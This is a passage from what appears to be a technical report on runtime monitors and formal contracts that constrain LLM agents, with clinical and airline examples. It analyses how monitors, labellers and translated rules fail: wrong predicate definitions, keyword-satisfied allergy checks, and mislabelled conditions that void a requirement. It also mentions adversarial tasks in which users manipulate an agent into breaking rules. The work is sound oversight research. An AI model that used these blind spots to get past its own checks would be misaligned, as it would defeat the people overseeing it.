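AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defines the policy. To help with this, the June update added one tool that uses the customer's own tests to help fix faulty rules and another that deals with ambiguous variables. The tests serve much the same purpose as AutoCedar's target, except that they cover only individual examples. Customers should keep some tests out of this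 process, because a policy adjusted to pass one set of tests may still fail others.

### AWS Greenlight

AWS has also applied these methods to agents' actions. Its Policy feature for the agent platform Bedrock AgentCore translates plain-language rules into Cedar. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes how a gateway checks every request from an agent to a tool against these rules. AWS has since added Dogwood, an open-source language for ordering rules that Cedar can't express by itself. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* presents a tool that drafts Dogwood rules from policy documents, including limits on how often an agent may act and requirements that certain steps come first.

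Greenlight, a newer service for governing agents, entered preview on 1 December 2026. DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Kontrolden çıkan yapay zeka ajanları matematikle durdurulacak* says that Greenlight uses Dogwood and presents its proposed rules in plain language, with the formal version available for inspection.

According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, a language model drafts the rules from materials the customer selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Greenlight then checks for conflicting rules and for ways an agent could exceed its approved access. Before accepting a change, the customer can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. Once the customer approves the rules, Greenlight enforces them outside the agent, through either the AgentCore gateway or an open-source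 sandbox called Strands Box.

The preview of blocked calls could help a policy's owner the way the table of requests does for the hospital. The ward manager would immediately see the problem in a recorded call from a night-shift doctor. But recorded calls cover only situations that have already come up.

Greenlight also infers rules from past behaviour. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports that this is meant to capture details nobody wrote down. It could help find forgotten exceptions, but it could also turn bad habits into rules. If staff regularly sent summaries before the test results arrived, the logs would support a rule that permits it. Someone therefore has to compare the inferred rules with the written policy.

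### What the proof covers

Shawn Bice, the AWS vice president responsible for AI services, said that the proof applies only to the rules and the system that the customer has specified and modelled, according to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, went further at the launch, saying that mathematical logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation", ITWeb reports. That is too strong, because a model interprets the policy before the proof begins.

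Bice's main example in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *A ‘Doctor Strange' moment for AI?*, is an airline agent that can cancel, refund or change tickets but must never leave a passenger stranded. A solver searches for any sequence of permitted actions that breaks this rule. If it finds one, the airline has a specific counterexample that shows what to fix. If none exists, the rule holds for every sequence in the model, including ones no tester would have thought to try.

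To run this search, the solver needs a definition of "stranded" in terms of the airline's data. The translator might choose "has no confirmed onward booking". If the agent moves a passenger from a Monday flight to a Thursday one, she still has a confirmed booking, so the solver would find no violation, even though she may spend three nights at the airport. The proof would be correct for that definition, but the airline almost certainly intended a stricter rule.

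The model of the airline's systems can also be wrong. The proof may assume that a confirmed booking guarantees a seat, while the real booking service sometimes confirms a seat and cancels it an hour later. The proof also doesn't cover connections that bypass the gateway. If the translator left out the sentence about stranded passengers, the solver would not check that rule and could still report that the agent complies with every rule it was given.

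## Deciding whether a condition holds in a conversation or record

A monitor can't apply even a correctly translated rule until something decides whether the rule's predicates are true. Suppose a hospital's symptom checker must never give a diagnosis. A patient describes a rash, and the assistant could answer in several ways:

- "You have shingles."
- "This sounds like shingles, but a doctor needs to look at it."
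- "Shingles usually starts as a painful rash on one side of the body."
- "Your doctor recorded shingles in March."

"You have shingles" breaks the rule, and the sentence about March only repeats what a doctor decided. Clinicians could disagree about the other two, since a patient who has just described such a rash may take either as a diagnosis. The condition "The customer received a risk warning" is no easier to judge, because the assistant might have sent the full text, a link to it, or half of it in its own words. The developers have to write down which cases count before they choose a labeller, or they can't tell whether its labels are right.

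### Choosing a labeller

Alamdari and colleagues count almost anything that turns a conversation into values as a labeller, including unit tests, classifiers, human feedback and language models. The main options differ in cost and in the mistakes they tend to make:

| Labeller | Cost | Same answer every time? | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field test, such as "approved equals true" | Almost nothing | Yes | The field is missing or out of date, or means something else |
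| Text pattern, such as "you have" plus a disease name | Little per message, but someone has to maintain the list | Yes | Misses paraphrases and matches denials ("I can't say that you have shingles") |
| Trained classifier | Many labelled examples at the start, then little per message | Usually, until someone retrains it | Fails on wording unlike its training examples |
| Language-model judge | One model call per check, often taking seconds | Not always, and a new model version can change the answers | Reads the definition too broadly or too narrowly |
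| Person | Minutes per conversation | No, especially in borderline cases | Loses concentration, or reads the definition differently from a colleague |

Tests on recorded fields depend on what the surrounding software records. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs from three benchmarks through MonPoly, an existing monitor for a temporal logic that can handle time limits and data values. The recordings rarely included approvals and never timestamps. With such records, a monitor can't check a rule like "pay only within an hour of an approval", and can do little more than flag payments as a risky type of action. An organisation therefore has to decide what its systems will log before it writes rules that refer to past events.

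Developers can sometimes turn a text predicate into a field test, as with the "request a refund" button suggested earlier. If a program sends the bank's risk warning word for word, a field test can show whether the warning was sent, though not whether the customer read it. This doesn't work for diagnoses, because the assistant can phrase them in many ways.

### Labels from a model, order from logic

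TRAC, the system by Alamdari and colleagues, uses a language model to answer small questions about individual steps, and temporal logic to determine what those answers imply about compliance with the rule.

Suppose a bank's assistant must not recommend a product until it has given a risk warning. For each message, the labeller decides whether it recommends a product and whether it gives the warning. The monitor applies the rule to these labels without reading the messages, so the labeller doesn't need to know the rule. If the labeller finds a recommendation at turn 5 and the warning only at turn 9, the monitor reports a violation at turn 5. TRAC also saves each step that changed what the rule still requires, along with that step's text and labels, so a reviewer can check whether the assistant really recommended a product at turn 5.

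In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) also sees formal methods and language models as complementary. Formal methods give strong guarantees but depend on complete models and static assumptions, while language models are good at translating ordinary language into formal terms.

The obvious alternative is to give a language model the whole log and the rules and ask it to list the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared such judges with TRAC on logs from three simulated environments: a delivery puzzle with 20 packages and 27 rules, a cooking game with four rules, and a science game with five. Some judges received only the rules and the log, some also received examples, and some received examples and the correct labels for every step. They scored each method over 40 runs by F1, which is high only if most reported violations are real and most real violations are reported.

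TRAC with a language model as labeller scored highest, and even small labelling models matched or beat the largest judges. Giving the judges correct labels didn't reliably help them, so recognising individual events can't have been their only problem. The table gives the labelling accuracy of the smallest model and two larger ones:

| Labeller | Delivery puzzle | Cooking game | Science game |
|---|---|---|---|
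| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

All six models tested on the delivery puzzle scored between 77% and 79%. One possible reason is that the labelling prompt covers a single action, while some of the rules depend on the results of earlier actions, such as whether a space in the truck is free. A larger model would not help with those rules unless it was also given the history.

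The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the correct answers came from TRAC given perfect labels, while the judges worked from English versions of the rules. A judge would have lost points for reading an English rule in a reasonable but different way. The language in the games is also much simpler than that of patients or bank customers, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

### Where judges lose track

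To find out why the judges failed, Alamdari and colleagues generated traces whose steps were easy to label. Each step was a sentence about, for example, a red oval beside a deer, and the model had to say whether event B occurred after event A. The researchers varied the gap between the two events from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models became less accurate at a gap of about 10 steps and eventually did little better than guessing. The most capable models tested remained accurate.

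The frontier models' accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced this rule with one that had 16 alternative sequences of events. Accuracy showed the same pattern when the number of rules rose from 1 to 20, and when each step described more objects. The researchers tried seven kinds of rule in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the formula added, and no wording worked reliably better than the others.

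A gap of 10 steps is short for an agent. A hospital assistant might read the allergy list, look up three test results, exchange several messages with the prescriber, and then order the drug. A small model that judges the whole log could easily misjudge whether the allergy check came before the order.

The judges had no tools and had to answer "valid" or "invalid". A current model that can write and run a short program to search the trace would probably do much better. But it would be using code to work out the order of events, which is much the same division of labour as in TRAC.

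### Intervening before a violation

An extended version of TRAC tries to predict violations. It has the model generate several possible continuations, up to three steps ahead, and estimates how often they break a rule. If the risk exceeds a threshold, TRAC intervenes. Alamdari and colleagues tested three interventions:

- Generate five candidate actions and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
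- Add a plain-language reminder of the rule at risk to the prompt.
- Let a copy of the model choose the next action after seeing only the rules and the past actions, not the task.

Over 40 runs per method, the interventions reduced violations in all three environments, and every combination of model and environment benefited from at least one. The size of the effect varied, so developers would have to test which intervention suits their agent. Task scores did not fall significantly. The researchers chose models that still broke rules fairly often, so the interventions may help a stronger agent less.

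Prediction adds little for a single forbidden tool call, which a monitor can block. It is more useful when an allowed action would make a later duty impossible, such as closing a customer's account before sending a required confirmation. Generating the extra continuations takes time and money at every step.

### Predicates in a specialist's words

Specialists often know what a predicate means but can't program it. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RVLLM*, let them define it in a sentence. Their system, RvLLM, has a specification language called ESL, in which every predicate has a description in ordinary language. They demonstrate it with a Singapore regulation that bans chewing gum on railway premises. With the descriptions paraphrased, the specification looks like this:

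```
ChewGum(x)   := x chews any kind of gum, or tries to
InRailway(x) := x is somewhere on the railway's property

InRailway(x) => not ChewGum(x)
```

A language model reads a text, lists the people and objects in it, and marks each predicate as true, false or unknown. In one example, Alex chews gum on a crowded train and the gum lands on a stranger's shirt. The model marks ChewGum as true for Alex and unknown for the stranger. Applying the rule with ordinary logic then shows that Alex broke it. If the rules imply a new fact, RvLLM can query the original model about that fact and check whether the answer matches.

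ESL rules have the form "if this, then that" and contain no operators for the order of events. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the language is limited, but developers could combine its natural-language predicates with a temporal monitor.

In the railway case study, a research scientist spent three days encoding 31 of the 53 regulations. The researchers then gave 13 models short scenarios, 280 with a violation and 24 without, and asked them to detect the violations. They compared each model's own answer with a combined result, which counted a scenario as a violation if either the model or RvLLM flagged it. Four of the models show the range:

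| Model | Violations caught: alone | Violations caught: with RvLLM | Safe scenarios cleared: alone | Safe scenarios cleared: with RvLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 11.8% | 30.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 81.1% | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.0% | 87.2% | 100% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.3% | 94.0% | 87.0% | 82.6% |

Across all 13 models, RvLLM raised the share of violations caught by 15.7 to 50.2 percentage points. Some improvement was almost inevitable, because a second check whose flags always count can only add to the violations caught. The comparison doesn't include a model that tries twice, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the encoded regulations. The second check can also only add false alarms, most of which Zhang and colleagues attribute to inaccurate or incomplete labelling. For Gemini, the drop of 17.4 points corresponds to four scenarios,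 so the false-alarm rate is very uncertain.

### How false alarms add up

A labeller with a low error rate per message can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it wrongly finds a diagnosis in 1% of harmless messages. If its mistakes are independent, a conversation of 20 harmless messages has a 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 chance of passing without a flag, so the labeller flags about 18% of these conversations. If the mistakes cluster, for instance because one patient keeps raising a topic that confuses the labeller, they affect fewer conversations.

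Suppose also that 1% of conversations contain a diagnosis and the labeller catches 95% of those. Among 10,000 conversations, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 that break the rule and wrongly flags about 1,803 of the other 9,900, so only one flag in twenty is correct.

The railway study would not have revealed this problem, because 92% of its scenarios contained violations. About 98% of the flags from Gemini with RvLLM were correct. If only 1% of scenarios contained violations, fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates.

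A second labeller can make this better or worse, depending on how the developers combine the two. The table assumes that both have the error rates above and make independent mistakes, and that each bad conversation contains one diagnosis:

| Flag the conversation if | Violations caught, out of 100 | Clean conversations flagged, out of 9,900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only labeller flags it | 95 | 1,803 | 5% |
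| Either of two labellers flags it | Nearly 100 | 3,277 | 3% |
| Both labellers flag it | 90 | 328 | 22% |
| Both labellers flag the same message | 90 | 20 | 82% |

Requiring two labellers to agree on the same message removes nearly all the false alarms but misses five more violations. The gain shrinks if the labellers tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely if they use the same model.

A human reviewer could also check the flags. At three minutes each, the single labeller's 1,898 flags would take 95 hours. If the reviewer confirms 90% of the real violations and dismisses 98% of the false alarms, she will confirm about 86 real violations and 36 false alarms, so 70% of the confirmed flags will be right. If she reads only the 418 conversations that both labellers flag, she will need 21 hours and confirm about 81 real violations and 7 false alarms. The 90% rate may be too high for a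 reviewer who has just dismissed 30 false alarms in a row.

The reviewer never sees the five violations that the single labeller missed, because they are among the 8,102 unflagged conversations. A random sample of 500 unflagged conversations would have a 73% chance of containing none of the five. To measure how many violations a labeller misses, developers need a test set with many known violations, including the borderline phrasings they decided how to classify when they defined the predicate.

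Developers can also reduce false alarms by requesting fewer labels. Alamdari and colleagues note that their monitor can wait to evaluate parts of a formula until it needs them. Once the bank's assistant has given its risk warning, the rule permits recommendations, so the monitor can stop checking for them. If the warning always comes in the third message, the labeller can wrongly report a recommendation in only three messages instead of 20, and the share of clean conversations it flags falls from 18% to 3%.

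### Which guarantees survive

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's verdicts are correct if the labeller finds every relevant predicate and never assigns a wrong one. In that case, once TRAC reports that the rule has been violated or satisfied, nothing later in the session could change that outcome.

If the labeller makes mistakes, the monitor still derives its verdict exactly from the labels, but the verdict may be wrong about what happened. A session with 20 steps and five predicates needs 100 labels. If each label is 98% likely to be right and errors are independent, all 100 are right in only 13% of sessions. Many wrong labels don't change the verdict, however. For example, the verdict stays the same if the labeller misses a second risk warning after detecting the first.

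A false positive from the labeller can either raise a false alarm or hide a violation, depending on the rule. If the assistant must not give a diagnosis and the labeller wrongly finds one, the monitor reports a violation that never happened. If the assistant must give a risk warning at some point and the labeller wrongly finds one, the monitor accepts a session that broke the rule. With a 1% error rate per message, this would happen in about 18% of the 20-message conversations that contain no warning. Developers should therefore set the labeller to require stronger evidence for a warning than for a diagnosis.

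Errors in judging a rule's condition can have an even larger effect. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* discusses requirements of the form "if *a* always holds, then *b* must always hold". In standard temporal logic, a single step where *a* is false satisfies the whole requirement, even if *b* is also false. Suppose *a* is "the customer is writing in English" and *b* is "the assistant gives no investment advice". If the labeller mistakes one message full of product names for another language, the assistant can give investment advice for the whole session without violating the requirement. The paper uses rLTL, a logic with graded verdicts, in which a mild failure of *a* allows only a mild failure of *b*.

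An organisation can estimate its overall violation rate even if most individual flags are wrong, as long as it knows the labeller's error rates. In the diagnosis example, the labeller flags 18.98% of all conversations, compared with 18.21% of clean ones and 95% of those with a violation. The estimated violation rate is (18.98 − 18.21) / (95 − 18.21), or 1%. But this estimate is sensitive to small errors in the assumed rates. If the labeller actually flags 19% of clean conversations, the same data are consistent with no violations.

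## A contract for a clinical assistant

Hospitals were running machine-readable rules decades before language models could draft an order. A contract can borrow several things from the languages used to write those rules, although they were not designed to restrain an agent.

### Medicine's own formal languages

Arden Syntax, which dates from 1989, handles one decision at a time. Each program, called a medical logic module, specifies the event that starts it, the data it needs, a condition and an action. A module might start whenever the laboratory stores a new potassium result, compare the result with a limit and alert the ward. AgentSpec's trigger rules follow much the same pattern. The standard covers the logic but not the database query, which each hospital writes for its own system between curly brackets. A hospital that borrows a module therefore has to work out again which stored value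 counts as "the potassium result". A hospital that borrowed a contract would have to do the same for the contract's predicates.

Clinical Quality Language (CQL), from the health data standards body HL7, expresses conditions over patient records. Hospitals use it mainly for quality measures, such as the share of diabetic patients who had a certain blood test this year. A condition for penicillin allergy could look like this:

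```
define "Has penicillin allergy":
  exists [AllergyIntolerance: "Penicillin allergy codes"]
```

The last name in the condition refers to a shared list of codes, so the condition means the same thing at any two hospitals that use that list. The condition is false for a patient with an empty allergy list, even if nobody asked about allergies.

Other languages describe whole guidelines. Many of them include free text with no clear meaning, but *Improving medical protocols by formal methods* (ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues, 2006) names two exceptions, PROforma and Asbru. PROforma builds a guideline from plans, decisions, actions and enquiries. Each decision lists options with arguments for and against them, which could help an assistant present a case that it must refer to a person under the contract.

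Asbru treats a guideline as a hierarchy of plans that run over time. A plan has conditions for starting, aborting and completing, and these can include time windows, such as "between four and six hours after the plan started". A plan can also state intentions. *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance*, which applies Asbru to a type 2 diabetes guideline, distinguishes process intentions, such as giving a beta blocker twice a day, from outcome intentions, such as bringing diastolic blood pressure below 85 mmHg. Only the process intention could go into an assistant's guarantee, because the assistant can't control a patient's blood pressure.

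### Defects in a published guideline

The EU-funded Protocure project, which ten Teije and colleagues describe, tested whether formal methods could improve real guidelines. One of its two cases was the American Academy of Pediatrics' ten-page guideline on jaundice in healthy newborns. High levels of bilirubin in the blood cause jaundice and can harm the nervous system. Doctors often treat the condition with light (phototherapy). The Asbru version of the guideline had about 40 plans and filled 18 pages even in a simplified notation.

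Before anyone tried to prove anything, the translation exposed 17 problems in the jaundice guideline: ten gaps, six inconsistencies and one ambiguity. For example, the guideline warns of a "rapid" rise in bilirubin without defining "rapid". It applies only to healthy newborns and doesn't count babies with jaundice in their first 24 hours as healthy, yet it recommends a blood test for those babies. The other guideline, a Dutch one on type 2 diabetes, had 44 problems, 38 of them gaps. Both guidelines had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. A panel of medical experts judged the problems serious.

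The researchers then tried to prove that the plans achieve their intentions. The plan for intensive phototherapy is meant to lower bilirubin by at least 1 mg per decilitre within four to six hours. After earlier attempts had exposed errors, the researchers proved this with a theorem prover called KIV, in more than a thousand automatic steps. The formula requires the fall only while the plan is active, and the plan is supposed to abort if bilirubin doesn't fall, so the proof doesn't show that phototherapy works.

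In *Verification of Medical Guidelines by Model Checking*, Bäumler, Balser and colleagues (2006) searched the same model automatically for sequences of events that break a rule. They checked about 400 properties in 3.5 hours and assumed nothing about how a patient's readings might change. They found a case in which bilirubin doesn't fall within six hours but the plan continues.

The published abort condition shows how this can happen. It stops the plan if bilirubin is in the range for intensive treatment and isn't falling enough. It also stops the plan if bilirubin is outside that range, unless the baby was moved to intensive treatment because ordinary phototherapy failed. A baby moved for that reason, whose bilirubin stays in the lower range without falling, meets neither condition. Bäumler and colleagues attribute such cases to an oversight by the people who wrote the Asbru model, not to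 the guideline. A hospital that formalises its own policy should expect errors in both the policy and the formal model, and should check the source text before deciding which is wrong.

### Five clauses

Suppose a hospital assistant reads records and prepares orders for a prescriber. Each draft order has a number that fixes the patient, the drug and the dose, and any change to these produces a new number. The assistant submits orders through a tool that a monitor guards. A small contract could have five clauses:

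| Clause | What must hold when the assistant submits an order | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Right patient | The order and the prescriber's open record have the same patient number | The monitor |
| Allergy check | A current check found no conflict, or the prescriber has overridden it | A drug-checking program or the prescriber |
| Dose range | Dose, unit and frequency are within the hospital's limits for this patient | The monitor, using a table that pharmacists maintain |
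| Confirmation | The prescriber has approved this order number | The prescriber |
| Danger signs | No danger sign is still waiting for a referral | The monitor for measurements, a labeller for messages |

The Cedar rules that Mondl and colleagues published for a medical records assistant show how such clauses can go wrong. Their patient-identity rule assumes the first patient number in a session is correct and blocks calls about any other patient. If the assistant first opens the record of the wrong J. Martin, the rule blocks calls about the right one. The number should therefore come from outside the assistant, for example from the record the prescriber has open.

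The confirmation rule's predicate is weaker than its description. The description requires confirmation of "the exact intended content", but the predicate is true if the assistant has restated the patient's record number and date of birth and the user's last message is a confirmation. A "yes" to "Is this J. Martin, born 14 March?" could therefore authorise an order for any drug. Linking the approval to an order number prevents this.

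The dose clause needs limits that somebody has to supply. The dosing rule in the same set checks only that an order states its timing, route and amount, so an order for a thousand times the right dose would pass. *From correct arithmetic to clinical safety*, one developer's account of paediatric calculators, notes that recommendations vary between sources and hospitals for several rules in a group that includes potassium infusion limits and fluid volumes for burns. The contract should therefore name the hospital's chosen table of limits and its version.

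A per-kilogram limit alone isn't enough either. At 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram, a child who weighs 12 kg should get 180 mg. If someone has entered her weight in pounds, as 26, the same calculation gives 390 mg, and a check that uses the recorded weight accepts it. A second limit, based on age, would catch the mistake.

The clause on danger signs combines a prohibition with a duty:

G(danger → (¬submit U refer))

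Once a danger sign appears, the assistant may not submit any order until it has referred the patient to a clinician, and it must make the referral before the session ends. The monitor can't make the model refer anyone, so it would be simpler for the monitor to page the clinician directly. The predicate `danger` should be true only when a new sign appears. Otherwise, a patient who mentions the same chest pain in six messages triggers six referrals, and the clinician may start to ignore them.

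### Testing the allergy clause

The obvious version of the allergy clause requires the assistant to read the patient's allergy list before it submits an order:

G(submit(o) → O read(o))

Here `o` is the order number, `read(o)` means that the allergy list for that order's patient loaded successfully, and O ("once") means that the condition after it held at this step or an earlier one.

This clause accepts an assistant that opens the list, finds "penicillin: anaphylaxis" and submits an order for amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. The trace contains the required read, and the formula does not refer to the list's contents. The hospital can fix this by having a separate program compare the list with the order and making the clause depend on the result.

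That program can't just compare words, because "amoxicillin" doesn't contain "penicillin". It needs a table of ingredients and drug families. Even then, some pairs of drug and allergy have no simple answer. Cephalosporins are related to penicillins, but most patients with a recorded penicillin allergy tolerate them, so blocking them all would deny many patients a suitable drug. Allowing them all would put a few patients at risk. The program therefore needs a third answer, "ask a pharmacist", which turns this part of the clause into a referral rule. The severity of the recorded reaction also matters, since some entries describe nausea rather than an allergy.

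An empty allergy list may only mean that nobody asked. RvLLM, the checker by Zhang and colleagues, can mark a predicate as unknown, but in the simpler of its two modes it skips any rule for which the text doesn't supply all the information. A clinical contract should instead hold the order until somebody has asked the patient. If the patient reports no allergies, staff should record that explicitly so that the contract doesn't block the order again in the next session.

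The information can also change after the check. If the program approves amoxicillin and the patient then says that her last course gave her hives, the approval should lapse.

The allergy service might be down when an unconscious patient needs an antibiotic immediately. It is safer to let the prescriber override the check for one order number, with a recorded reason, than to let the assistant decide which orders are emergencies and exempt them, because a mistake by the model would then remove the protection. The prescriber can also order the drug directly without the assistant, so blocking the assistant needn't delay treatment. Ordering directly only works if the hospital keeps the ordinary ordering system running and staff still know how to use it.

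The revised clause is:

G(submit(o) → (¬news(o) S (clear(o) ∨ override(o))))

In words, the program must have cleared the order or the prescriber must have overridden the check, and no new allergy information about the patient may have arrived since. The two versions treat the cases differently:

| Case | List read first | Revised clause |
|---|---|---|
| The list says "no known allergies" | Allowed | Allowed |
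| The list is empty | Allowed | Blocked until someone asks the patient |
| The list says penicillin, and the order is for amoxicillin | Allowed | Blocked |
| The list says penicillin, and the order is for a cephalosporin | Allowed | Blocked until a pharmacist clears it |
| The patient mentions hives after the check | Allowed | Blocked until a new check |
| The list won't load in an emergency | Blocked | Allowed if the prescriber overrides |

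The clause still depends on `news`, and a labeller has to recognise that "I came up in lumps last time" is allergy information.

Mondl and colleagues chose a much weaker predicate. Their allergy rule allows a medication order once an earlier user message matches a pattern built from words such as "allergy", "reviewed" or "none", and it never checks the record. They may have had little choice, since none of the tools named in their rules reads an allergy list. But a rule called "allergy check before medication" could easily lead a hospital to think that a program had compared the drug with the list.

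### Hand-coded rules on MedAgentBench

MedAgentBench tests a medical records assistant on 300 tasks, such as looking up patients' records and ordering drugs. The benchmark came without a safety policy, so Hong and colleagues generated one. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 rules from a description of the assistant and its tools. An automated hazard analysis then produced 5,138 further requirements. The researchers sampled 205 of these and had a model merge them into 77. They then picked 20 of the 77 at random and split them into 38 distinct rules, which brought the total to 88.

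Automating these steps kept the researchers from favouring rules that were easy to enforce. It also meant that chance decided which hazards the policy covers and that no clinician checked the result. The policy is adequate for comparing enforcement methods, but a hospital could not use it as a safety standard.

The researchers coded 23 of the rules by hand as checks and tested GPT-5 with three sets of tools. The first had only generic commands for reading and writing records. The second had eight specific tools, such as one for ordering medication. The third added the checks to those eight tools. A language model played the user. A model also generated 391 adversarial tasks, in which the user tries to manipulate the assistant into breaking a rule. The researchers tested a sample of 50 of these.

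| Tools | Ordinary tasks with a violation | Ordinary tasks completed | Adversarial tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic commands | 39% | 64% | 78% |
| Eight specific tools | 23% | 59% | 62% |
| Eight tools with checks | 0% | 67% | 0% |

The checks guarantee the violation rates of zero by rejecting every call that breaks one of the 23 rules. The other violation rates include runs that the researchers counted as unsafe because the assistant couldn't supply information that a check needed, such as evidence of authorisation.

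The checks didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. The assistant completed significantly more tasks with them than with the same eight tools without checks, though not significantly more than with generic commands. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked call helps because the error message explains what went wrong and the assistant can try again. Another possible reason is that the checked versions of six of the eight tools took extra information as input, which may have prompted the assistant to look it up. The study doesn't separate the two explanations.

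### Replaying the runs with translated rules

Mondl and colleagues used language models to translate the same policy into Cedar and replayed recorded runs from all three sets of tools. They counted a run as blocked if Cedar would have rejected at least one of its tool calls.

| Tools | Ordinary runs blocked | Ordinary runs with a write blocked | Adversarial runs blocked | Adversarial runs with a write blocked |
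|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic commands | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
| Eight specific tools | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 |
| Eight tools with checks | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

They take the high rates as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones. But a monitor that rejected every write would also score 100% in both columns for runs with a write. The ordinary tasks were not designed to provoke violations, and many can't be completed without a write. Unlike the SOPBench tests described earlier, the replay didn't measure how many tasks the assistant could still have completed. Because the runs were recorded, the assistant also couldn't respond to a block by correcting its call.

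Cedar must have blocked some useful work. If these are the runs that Hong and colleagues scored, about 201 of the 300 ordinary runs with checks completed their task and 99 did not. Cedar blocked 167, so at least 68 of those must have been successful. That is a third of the successful runs, and they had already passed the 23 hand-coded checks. Some may have broken other rules in the policy, but the published figures don't show how many.

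The number of times each rule fired gives a better idea of what the translated policy was blocking:

| Rule | Times it fired | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the patient's identity before a write | 416 | Written policy |
| Get confirmation before a write | 416 | Written policy |
| Make no tool call after a tool error | 346 | Written policy |
| Give service requests the priority "stat" (urgent) | 280 | Server code by Hong and colleagues |
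| Request at most 50 records at a time | 139 | Written policy, with the number added in translation |
| Confirm the allergy check before ordering medication | 3 | Written policy |

The first two rules are effectively one rule and have the same count, because both test the same value, which records whether the assistant restated the patient's identity and the user confirmed. They are also the only rules about writes that name what appears to be the generic write command, so the result of 89 out of 89 probably depends mostly on this value. According to Mondl and colleagues, the hand-coded checks already required the user to reply "CONFIRM" before a write, but Cedar still blocked 85 of the 86 runs with a write under those checks. Either other rules were responsible or the replay software failed to recognise the confirmations, and the counts don't show which because they aren't broken down by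 tool set.

The rule about tool errors forbids any tool call while the latest tool result is an error, so an assistant that corrects a badly formatted date and tries again would break it. But retrying in this way may have helped the assistant complete more tasks in the original experiment. Under the written policy, the assistant should stop, report the failure and propose safe next steps. A hospital would have to decide whether a corrected call is one of those steps.

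The priority rule comes from the code of the tool server that Hong and colleagues built for their experiment. It conflicts with the written policy, which forbids urgent priority unless the user asks for it. For a routine referral, "routine" breaks the priority rule and "stat" breaks the policy, so the assistant can satisfy both only by leaving the field empty. Mondl and colleagues added rules from the server code to match the hand-coded system and labelled their origin, which makes the problem easy to find. These rules account for about a third of all 2,758 firings.

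A run can be blocked even if it contains no write, although Mondl and colleagues say it can't. In their own results with the eight specific tools, Cedar blocked 173 runs, of which only 79 contained a write. The other 94 only read records or tried to. The limit of 50 records and the rule about tool errors probably explain many of these blocks. With generic commands, Cedar blocked only two runs without a write, perhaps because several of its rules about reading refer to the specific tools by name. Changing tool names can therefore change the block rate even if the assistant behaves no better or worse.

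The claim about coverage is also hard to verify, because the preprint doesn't state how many of the 88 rules the translation covers. The published set has 39 prohibitions, of which 19 cite the written policy and 20 cite the server code. One Cedar rule can cover several written ones, so the 19 aren't directly comparable with the 23 hand-coded rules, but they don't obviously support the claim of broader coverage. The set also begins with a rule that permits every action no other rule forbids. If the hospital added a tool for deleting records, most of the rules about writes wouldn't apply to it, because they list the tools they cover.

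### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from medical information, such as the patient's record or a guideline. Its recommendations must go to a health professional, not a patient. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

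The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. When only one option is clinically appropriate, it no longer intends to enforce device requirements on software that recommends only that option, provided the software meets the other conditions. The assistant in this section might qualify if it only prepares drafts and shows the prescriber the allergy list and dose table behind each one. An assistant that submits orders without approval, or advises patients about danger signs, probably would not. The confirmation clause helps, but a recorded click doesn't show that the prescriber had time to review anything.

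Software that does count as a device usually needs a new FDA review before a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get certain changes authorised in advance. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The guidance doesn't call for a formal contract, but a contract could supply some of the acceptance criteria. For instance, the protocol could require a new version of the assistant to satisfy all five clauses on a fixed set of test sessions. The manufacturer would still need clinical evidence, because an order can satisfy every clause and still be the wrong treatment.

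The plan should also specify which parts of the contract may change. Updating the dose table is a narrow change that pharmacists can check in advance. Replacing the language model is harder to justify, because the FDA expects the plan to describe specific changes that the manufacturer can validate, and a new model may behave differently in ways the five clauses don't cover. Removing the prescriber's confirmation would probably change the product's intended use, which a change control plan can't authorize.

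## A contract for a legal assistant

A contract for a legal assistant restricts a system that researches, drafts or advises. For example, it might require every case the assistant cites to exist. Such a contract is easy to confuse with law as code, because both turn legal language into formal rules, but law as code works out the legal result from the facts of a case. In 1986, Marek Sergot and colleagues encoded parts of the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a logic programming language, and López and Hildebrandt treat their work as a baseline for the field. A program of this kind can work out whether a child born in the UK is a British citizen.

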